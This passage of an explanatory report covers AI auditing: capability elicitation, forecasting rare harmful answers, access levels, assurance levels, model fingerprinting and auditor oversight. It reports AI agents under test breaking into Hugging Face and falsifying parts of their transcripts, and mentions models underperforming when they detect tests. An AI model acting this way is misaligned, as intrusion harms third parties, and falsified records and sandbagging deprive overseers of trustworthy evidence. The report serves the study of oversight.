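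The number of attempts can change the result considerably. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in 50% of single attempts but would complete about 66% of the tasks at least once in six attempts. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can see which attempt worked, and the lower one to a shop whose customers ask only once.

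Test scores may also understate what models can do outside the test. In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI agents had by then managed, though imperfectly, some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this much too low.

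A failed attempt to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it if the same effort would have succeeded with a more capable model. Kaur proposes checking this with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Suppose a team of testers reports success in 90% of campaigns against capable models and, because of false positives, in 10% of campaigns against incapable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. If the false-positive rate were 85%, it would divide them by only 1.5. According to Kaur, developers often build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. The comparison also assumes that the model under test does not underperform because it detects the test.

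### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Auditors can learn more from a test than how many prompts passed or failed. A prompt that draws a refusal in a test might still draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and this probability varies widely between prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than they test.

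They estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest values and extend the pattern. Their method assumes that when the number of prompts grows tenfold, the value of −ln(p) for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

| Riskiest prompt among | −ln(p) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
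| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

An auditor who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a larger group of users would probably send at least one prompt with a real chance of producing a bad answer.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of prompt-set sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler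 method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones, which would not hold if attackers learned from each refusal. The researchers checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas going from 3,000 tests to 100 million requests is a factor of more than 30,000. An auditor could reasonably act on an alarming forecast, but a reassuring one is much weaker evidence because the method relies on the part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

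### How findings expire

An accurate finding can go out of date when the developer updates the model, when the retailer changes its rules or lets the assistant issue refunds by itself, or when customers start using the assistant for something new. A finding about what the model can do can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because someone may discover a better way to prompt it or connect it to better tools.

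The pace of progress matters most for audits of the companies that build the leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold between annual audits. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. If the trend continues, the next annual audit will cover models that can do about 270 hours of skilled work, or nearly seven working weeks. An auditor who finds a company's safeguards adequate for today's models would therefore learn little about whether they will be adequate for next year's.

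The time horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would put annual growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold.

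Tenfold growth in time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, however, multiplying the time humans need by a given factor raised the difficulty for AI by a fairly steady amount. Today's leading models are well past that range, so the finding gives little reason to discount their recent growth. A tenfold yearly increase in time horizon would not mean a tenfold increase in risk, because longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous.

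Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The shop's certificate might apply only to a named version of the model, to refund rules dated 1 December and to an assistant that cannot issue refunds itself. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents and continuous automated checks on how the product behaves. METR has come to a similar view from its own work with developers. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising, for risks from misaligned models, than assessing one model when it goes on public sale.

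The proposal depends on someone noticing that a condition has failed. The retailer may not know when the developer changes the model, and it has an interest in vague conditions because a certificate that lapses every month is expensive to renew. Rerunning the original 3,000 conversations after each update would be a cheap way to catch large changes, but the developer could learn to pass them, so the auditor would need to keep replacing some.

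### The case for a reasoned argument

Some defenders of auditing reply that an audit does not have to prove the absence of risk, which nobody can do. It can examine a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and the auditor looks for gaps. Kane's procedure for educational tests has much the same form.

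This works well for the shop. The retailer might argue that few customers will lose money over invented refunds. The 3,000 clean tests suggest at most two cases a day, and staff review every refund that the assistant promises. If they catch nine mistakes in ten, about one case every five days would get past them. The auditor can check the staff's success rate directly and ask how they look up the rules. If they ask the assistant, they will repeat its mistakes, and their review will not catch them.

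Such an argument is harder to make about rare disasters. A developer might claim that its model lacks the ability to help build a weapon, but supporting that claim requires an upper limit on the model's ability, and tests provide only a lower limit. The developer might also claim that its filters would stop any misuse, but a few thousand blocked requests cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million. Combining the claims helps only if the safeguards fail independently, and a trick that gets an attacker past the filter may also work against the monitoring.

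Kaur suggests that developers state when a harm is too rare for testing to rule out, and name the other evidence they rely on. This would be better than reporting that testers "observed no harmful outputs". But there is no comparable statistical treatment yet for the other evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings, trials with human volunteers and expert judgement. Kaur is not confident that all of it can be combined into a single calculation, because real safety cases mix numbers with qualitative arguments. The auditor will have to use judgement, and two competent auditors may disagree about the same case.

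A safety case has a practical advantage over a score alone, because readers can see from its argument which changes would invalidate it. If the retailer stops the staff review, its safety case no longer holds, even though the assistant is as truthful as before.

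## What auditors are allowed to see

The retailer's auditor can read the refund rules and talk to the staff who check refunds. Examining the underlying model is harder, because the developer decides how much of the model and of its own operations outsiders can see, and the auditor has to take the rest on trust.

### From the public product to the staff

With only an ordinary customer account, an auditor can check how the public product responds to users on the day of the test, for example whether it refuses a dangerous request. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on the number of requests may also leave the auditor with too few results for sound statistics. This kind of testing starts only after release, when the product may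 already be harming people.

A developer can instead give the auditor a special interface before release. It may include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and a way to turn off the filters. The auditor can then measure what the model would do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, and can turn the safeguards back on to measure how much they prevent. The interface may also show the chain of thought, which helps to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that declines to. The auditor still has to trust that the developer supplied the version it plans to release, and may not notice if the model is hiding an ability.

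An auditor with access to the model's internals can search its activations for signs of test awareness that never appear in its output. An auditor who can train the model further can check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability that prompts did not. But an auditor with complete access to one model still learns nothing about the company's other models, such as one that only its staff use.

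With access to the training data, an auditor can search it for benchmark questions to find out whether contamination could explain a high score. With logs of computing use, the auditor can check the stated size of a training run and look for runs that the company did not mention. Both checks depend on the company having handed over all of its data and logs.

Internal documents include safety cases, incident reports and records of release decisions. An auditor can use them to judge whether the company followed its own rules and whether it published only its favourable test results, but has to trust that people wrote down what happened.

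Interviews with staff can show how people make decisions in practice. An engineer might explain that a mandatory safety review takes five minutes because nobody reads the results. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He exaggerates, but somebody has to explain which documents matter. Staff may be loyal to their employer or afraid of it, so an auditor would want to check their answers against the records.

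Researchers often call access "black-box" if the auditor sees only a model's answers, "grey-box" if the auditor sees some of its internals, and "white-box" if the auditor sees all of them. People use these labels loosely. For Charnock and colleagues, black-box access can include the chain of thought, whereas Brundage and colleagues call that grey-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

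### Are questions and answers enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early argument that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Charnock and colleagues build on it, arguing that deeper access reduces false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists but nobody finds it, and lets outsiders check the results that companies report. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers and the one by Brundage and colleagues, so the support is not entirely independent.

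*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also holds that query results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, but this argument has become weaker now that models are good at recognising tests.

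How much access an auditor needs probably depends on the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while auditors may need white-box access and comprehensive information for a model with a large jump in abilities.

Outside evaluators' access has changed slowly since 2024. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most still had the same access as the public. A few, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, had seen chains of thought, helpful-only models or some internal documents. Evaluators also had little time to design new tests or rerun faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. At Anthropic,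 they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but the company could redact some of what they publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor checked directly and how much they assumed. Each level includes the access granted at the level below and adds more.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
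|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents; usually for some weeks | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; full safety cases; interviews across departments; for months | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
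| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

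The levels support different conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could confirm that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An AAL-4 conclusion is meant to hold even if the company tries hard to cheat, which might make it strong enough for a treaty between the United States and China.

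In January 2026, audits had just reached AAL-1, the lowest level on this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that people in some other professions would not call such limited work an audit. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

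The main obstacle to the two higher levels is that an auditor would have to show that the company has left out nothing important. This is hard because an employee can disable a safeguard with a small change or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Compute accounting is a partial remedy. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year, and the auditor can account for 93. Any hidden training then used at most seven units. That would rule out a secret model that took 50 units to train, but not a small amount of extra training that removes an existing model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying rewards to whistleblowers.

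The higher levels also need continuous monitoring, and they conflict with company secrecy because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could help in principle, but they still take too much computation for practical use at this scale.

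### Is the tested model the one in use?

An auditor may test one model while customers use another. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. The product around the model may also have changed since the test, for example if the retailer has rewritten the assistant's standing instructions.

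At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to accept the company's word that the tested version matches the public one. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the two versions' statistical fingerprints. Suppose the auditor asks each version the same ambiguous question about refunds 200 times. The tested version recommends contacting the shop in 70% of its answers, and the public one in 55%. If the versions were identical, a gap that large would occur about once in 500 comparisons. The auditor would repeat this with many questions, allowing for a few gaps that arise by chance.

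Fingerprinting needs only black-box access, so an auditor can keep using it after the audit ends. But a small change to the system might not alter the answers to the chosen questions, and if the answers do differ, the auditor can't tell from them what caused the difference. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers need to establish more rigorously how well fingerprints detect changed weights, and that they have hardly studied whether fingerprints detect changes to instructions or filters.

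A stricter check uses cryptography. When the audit begins, the developer runs the model's file through a formula and gives the auditor the short code it produces. Changing even one weight would change the code, so the developer could not secretly substitute another file. The auditor would also need proof that the public servers are running that file, which suitable chips could provide by signing a record of what they run. Harmless repairs and dangerous alterations both change the code, so a mismatch would only be a reason to look again. The check would also miss new instructions and filters unless the developer had included them in the file.

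### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, sets out developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", but as a complement to internal testing. It notes that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may require a near-identical version of the model, which is often hard to provide. Some tests also rely on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the company cannot share securely, and few outside organisations can do work that is both rigorous and secure.

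Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Privacy law also restricts who can see some datasets, such as the shop's records of real conversations, which would include customers' names and addresses.

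Other industries let outsiders examine comparable secrets. Financial auditors read confidential accounts, and companies hire outsiders to attack their computer networks. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study the other company's secrets in an isolated "clean room", but its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. American regulators place inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks. An AI developer could have auditors work on its premises, using monitored computers and temporary accounts that open only the files they need. It could also let them analyse a model's internals through an interface without giving them a copy of the weights.

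These precedents largely resolve the objection about confidential documents, but they are less reassuring about weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's own machines, but a weaker reason to stop auditors from studying them there.

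Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't. A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, could hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

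If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can. They also warn that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, even though the auditors can see a company's financial records.

### What records showed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor from another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents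 had exchanged. From these they worked out roughly how many agents took part, the order of events and the reasons the agents gave. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so they could not have learned this by questioning it.

METR substantially expanded and revised its report as the records improved, so a report based only on the first of its three visits would have been noticeably worse. For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR tested the coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible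 for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems themselves, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would work. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only minor and obvious falsifications, but it might have missed more skilful ones.

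Three people could not read everything in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. They had about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and a request limit that rose tenfold between visits. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. Agents running on the same model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's account of those agents was misleading. Talking to nine OpenAI researchers helped the investigators understand how the company had assembled the data, which supports Chiodo's point about access to people.

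The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to go further, with outsiders examining whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, and for a law requiring it after serious incidents.

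### Testing without an invitation

Many researchers test public products without asking the company. They see less than an invited auditor, but they can check some claims better. A company may say, for example, that it detects people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To test this, a researcher has to look like any other customer, which isn't possible with an account that has special permissions.

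Such tests often break the company's terms of service, which exist to prevent real misuse. Researchers may therefore avoid the work, or keep quiet about their findings, for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith testing from legal claims and account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to follow disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and refrain from taking or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions, so an attacker could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher.

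Invited auditors may also need some protection. An auditing firm is usually much smaller than the developer, and might turn down the riskiest systems if one lawsuit over an honest finding could ruin it. But if the law protected the auditor and the developer too much, nobody would be liable when a system that had passed its audit caused harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want any safe harbour to be narrow.

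Even without a law, AI developers could publish rules that permit certain tests and promise not to retaliate against people who follow them. Many software firms already publish rules for reporting security flaws. If the retailer did this for its assistant, a journalist could open ten customer accounts and try to persuade the assistant to give refunds that the shop does not owe. She would be protected if she followed the rules, reported what she found and returned any money she received.

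## Who could audit, and how auditors are qualified and checked

Readers of an audit report can rarely repeat the auditor's work, so they need a reason to trust the auditor. They need less trust in a journalist who talks the shop's assistant into an undeserved refund and publishes the conversation, because they can judge the conversation themselves. Trust in an auditor depends partly on what kind of organisation it is and partly on whether anyone checks its work.

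### Five kinds of auditor

Mökander and colleagues list five kinds of organisation that could audit language models, each with a precedent in another industry. All five have some counterpart in AI, but most of these counterparts test models or write guidance and do not audit whole companies.

Private firms do most financial auditing, and the company under audit chooses and pays them. In AI, the cybersecurity assessor Schellman sells accredited assurance services, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's outside evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals understand governance and controls, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.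 Mökander and colleagues see constant pressure to innovate as private firms' main strength, because the technology changes so fast. They see the main weakness as the firms' need for good relations with developers to stay in business, which raises the risk of collusion.

The precedent for a government auditor is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve drugs before anyone can sell them. UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It tests leading models, often before release, but it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar testing within NIST, the government's standards agency. The EU AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under European law. It also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, the subject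 of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A government agency can apply the same rules to everyone and does not depend on winning customers. It can also use classified information. *Check Before Launch*, by the American think tank Third Way, argues that safety evaluations must involve agencies with classified knowledge that could bear on whether a model is safe to release. Mökander and colleagues worry that an "FDA for algorithms" might slow innovation and that other countries might not accept its judgement.

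The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded in 2023 and fund, is the closest thing to an industry body. It publishes guidance but does not audit its members. According to the Forum, member companies' own teams typically assess a model in two stages, first its dangerous abilities and then its safeguards.

A stronger industry body may follow. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposing a body like FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that licenses American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under government supervision. An industry body would have plenty of expertise, and members might share secrets with it more readily than with an outside auditor.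 But the members could agree on weak rules, or on expensive ones that keep new competitors out.

The Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry, is the precedent for nonprofit auditors. The best-known AI examples are METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

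These organisations have much of the relevant expertise, but they are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle". Some people also doubt their neutrality. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties may affect who believes a test result, though they do not make it wrong. AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, is a nonprofit that promotes audits but does not perform them.

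An international organisation would be most useful where countries distrust each other's agencies. Mökander and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which its member countries fund and run. AI has only a loose network of government institutes, launched in 2024. Its members have run joint tests, but it has no inspectors of its own and no right to enter a company. A body that had both could have wider legitimacy than any national agency, but it would need the consent of the countries where the leading developers are based, above all the United States and China.

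### How a profession makes an auditor credible

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether to trust the shop's auditor. In a mature profession, other people would already have vetted the auditor in five steps, so the group would not have to.

1. **Agree on criteria.** A standard defines what counts as a false statement to a customer. Another specifies how much evidence the auditor needs, such as how many conversations to sample and from which topics.
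2. **Set competence requirements.** The auditor passes exams, works under supervision and keeps training. For this audit, the requirements might cover sampling, testing language models and consumer law.
3. **Accredit the firm.** An authorised body examines the firm's staff, methods and safeguards against bias before the firm may issue certificates.
4. **Inspect finished work.** An inspector opens the file, marks 50 of the 500 conversations again and asks why none of them concerned warranties.
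5. **Impose sanctions.** If the auditor ignored the standard, the authorities can fine the firm, suspend the people responsible or withdraw the accreditation.

A standard for evidence should come before inspections and fines. Without one, an inspector who thinks 500 conversations were too few has only a personal opinion, and a firm could reasonably object to being fined for ignoring it. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, endorses much the same measures for AI auditors, including licences, ethical standards, peer review and inspection.

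Parts of this system exist for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their staff. National accreditation bodies can check those firms.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes from the AI Underwriting Company, which also insures agents. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs the AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a company's controls, such as those over security and confidentiality. The pairing adds technical tests of the agent, which testers repeat every quarter as risks change.

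The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposed a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for an AI assurance profession. The government that published it has since left office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on professionalising AI assurance, described the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc.

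| Step | Audits of American public companies | AI audits in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed accounting rules and auditing standards | Standards for managing AI and for agents; none settled for auditing a frontier developer |
| Competence | Exams and licences for accountants | Requirements for ISO certifiers; only plans for a wider profession |
| Accreditation | Firms must register with the national overseer | Available to ISO certifiers; state schemes for other auditors are new |
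| Inspection | Every year for the largest firms | Accreditation bodies review ISO certifiers; no routine inspection of frontier audits |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and loss of registration | Loss of accreditation for ISO certifiers; otherwise mainly loss of reputation |

The gaps matter because companies are already promising audits. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Companies could therefore meet it with audits of very different quality.

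### Why a management certificate says little about a model

The most developed part of the system certifies organisations rather than models. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses risks, keeps records, investigates problems and reviews its own performance, but does not have to query the model.

Suppose two retailers apply for the certificate. One allows its assistant to make false statements in at most 1% of conversations, while the other allows up to 10%. Both write down their limits, test the assistant monthly and report the results to management. Both could be certified, because the standard does not set a maximum rate of false statements. Customers therefore could not tell from the certificate which retailer's assistant is more truthful.

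The same applies to developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The certification was evidence about how the company organised its work, but it could not establish how models Anthropic had not yet built would behave.

Such a certificate still has some value, because a retailer with no procedure for recording complaints might never discover that its assistant misleads 14% of customers. In Mökander and colleagues' scheme, the certificate is useful evidence for a governance audit, but the model and application audits must still be done.

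### The American overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It registers the firms that audit public companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and punishes violations.

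Each year, inspectors examine a selection of audits from every firm with at least 100 public-company clients, and they visit smaller firms at least once every three years. The most common measure of a firm's performance is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

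| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rates probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The auditor may have reached the right conclusion without doing enough work to support it.

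Other figures are worse than those for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025. Regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

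The sharp improvement at the Big Four has two competing explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the improvement may instead reflect changes at the PCAOB, which inspects the firms. The SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell to 37 in 2025, down from 51, and that financial penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million.

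CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that better auditing fully explains the improved results. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, a drop that chance alone would produce only about once in 6,000 times if the quality of its audits had not changed. The PCAOB also approved the four firms' reports over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier it had dated all four on the same day. The delay might mean that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings, but the article acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps those discussions secret. The PCAOB may also have selected less risky audits to inspect, which would lower the rate even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed their standards.

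The record of financial auditing suggests that qualifications alone would not make AI auditors reliable. Accountants have licences, detailed standards and a century of practice, yet inspectors found that one in five of the Big Four audits they examined in 2024 lacked enough evidence. AI auditors would be new to the work and have less settled methods, so they would probably do worse at first, and someone would have to inspect their work from the start.

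A different problem with the recent figures is that outsiders can't tell whether a falling deficiency rate means that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. An AI overseer could make this easier to judge by choosing some of the audits it inspects at random every year, publishing how it chose the rest, and disclosing any finding that its board removed. It would also need funding that a hostile government could not easily cut.

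The template also fits AI imperfectly because there may be only a handful of frontier developers to audit, whereas the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms in 2025. An AI overseer could examine every audit, but a deficiency rate based on so few would mean very little. If it inspected six audits and found one deficient, the rate would be 17%, and changing one judgement would move it to zero or 33%. Detailed public reports on each audit would be more informative.

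### Too few auditors

The number of AI auditors depends on who counts as one. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance, but that only 84 specialised in it. Most of this work concerns ordinary products like the shop's assistant. Very few organisations can assess a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR, which had only three people on its Hugging Face investigation.

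Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls the field "dramatically under-resourced", and the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* attributes the strongest independent work to a few small groups, naming METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Fathom and the article's writer both favour a new market for private verifiers, so they have reason to emphasise the shortage, but their opponents don't seem to claim that auditors are plentiful. Training more will take time, and developers compete for the same people.

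Rapid growth could also lower quality. Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a newly qualified firm could audit simple systems before it takes on a frontier developer. Where no single organisation has all the skills needed, they would let several work together. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Using several organisations in this way would be valuable where the science is unsettled, but it also requires more auditors.

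### What the Center for Democracy and Technology wants

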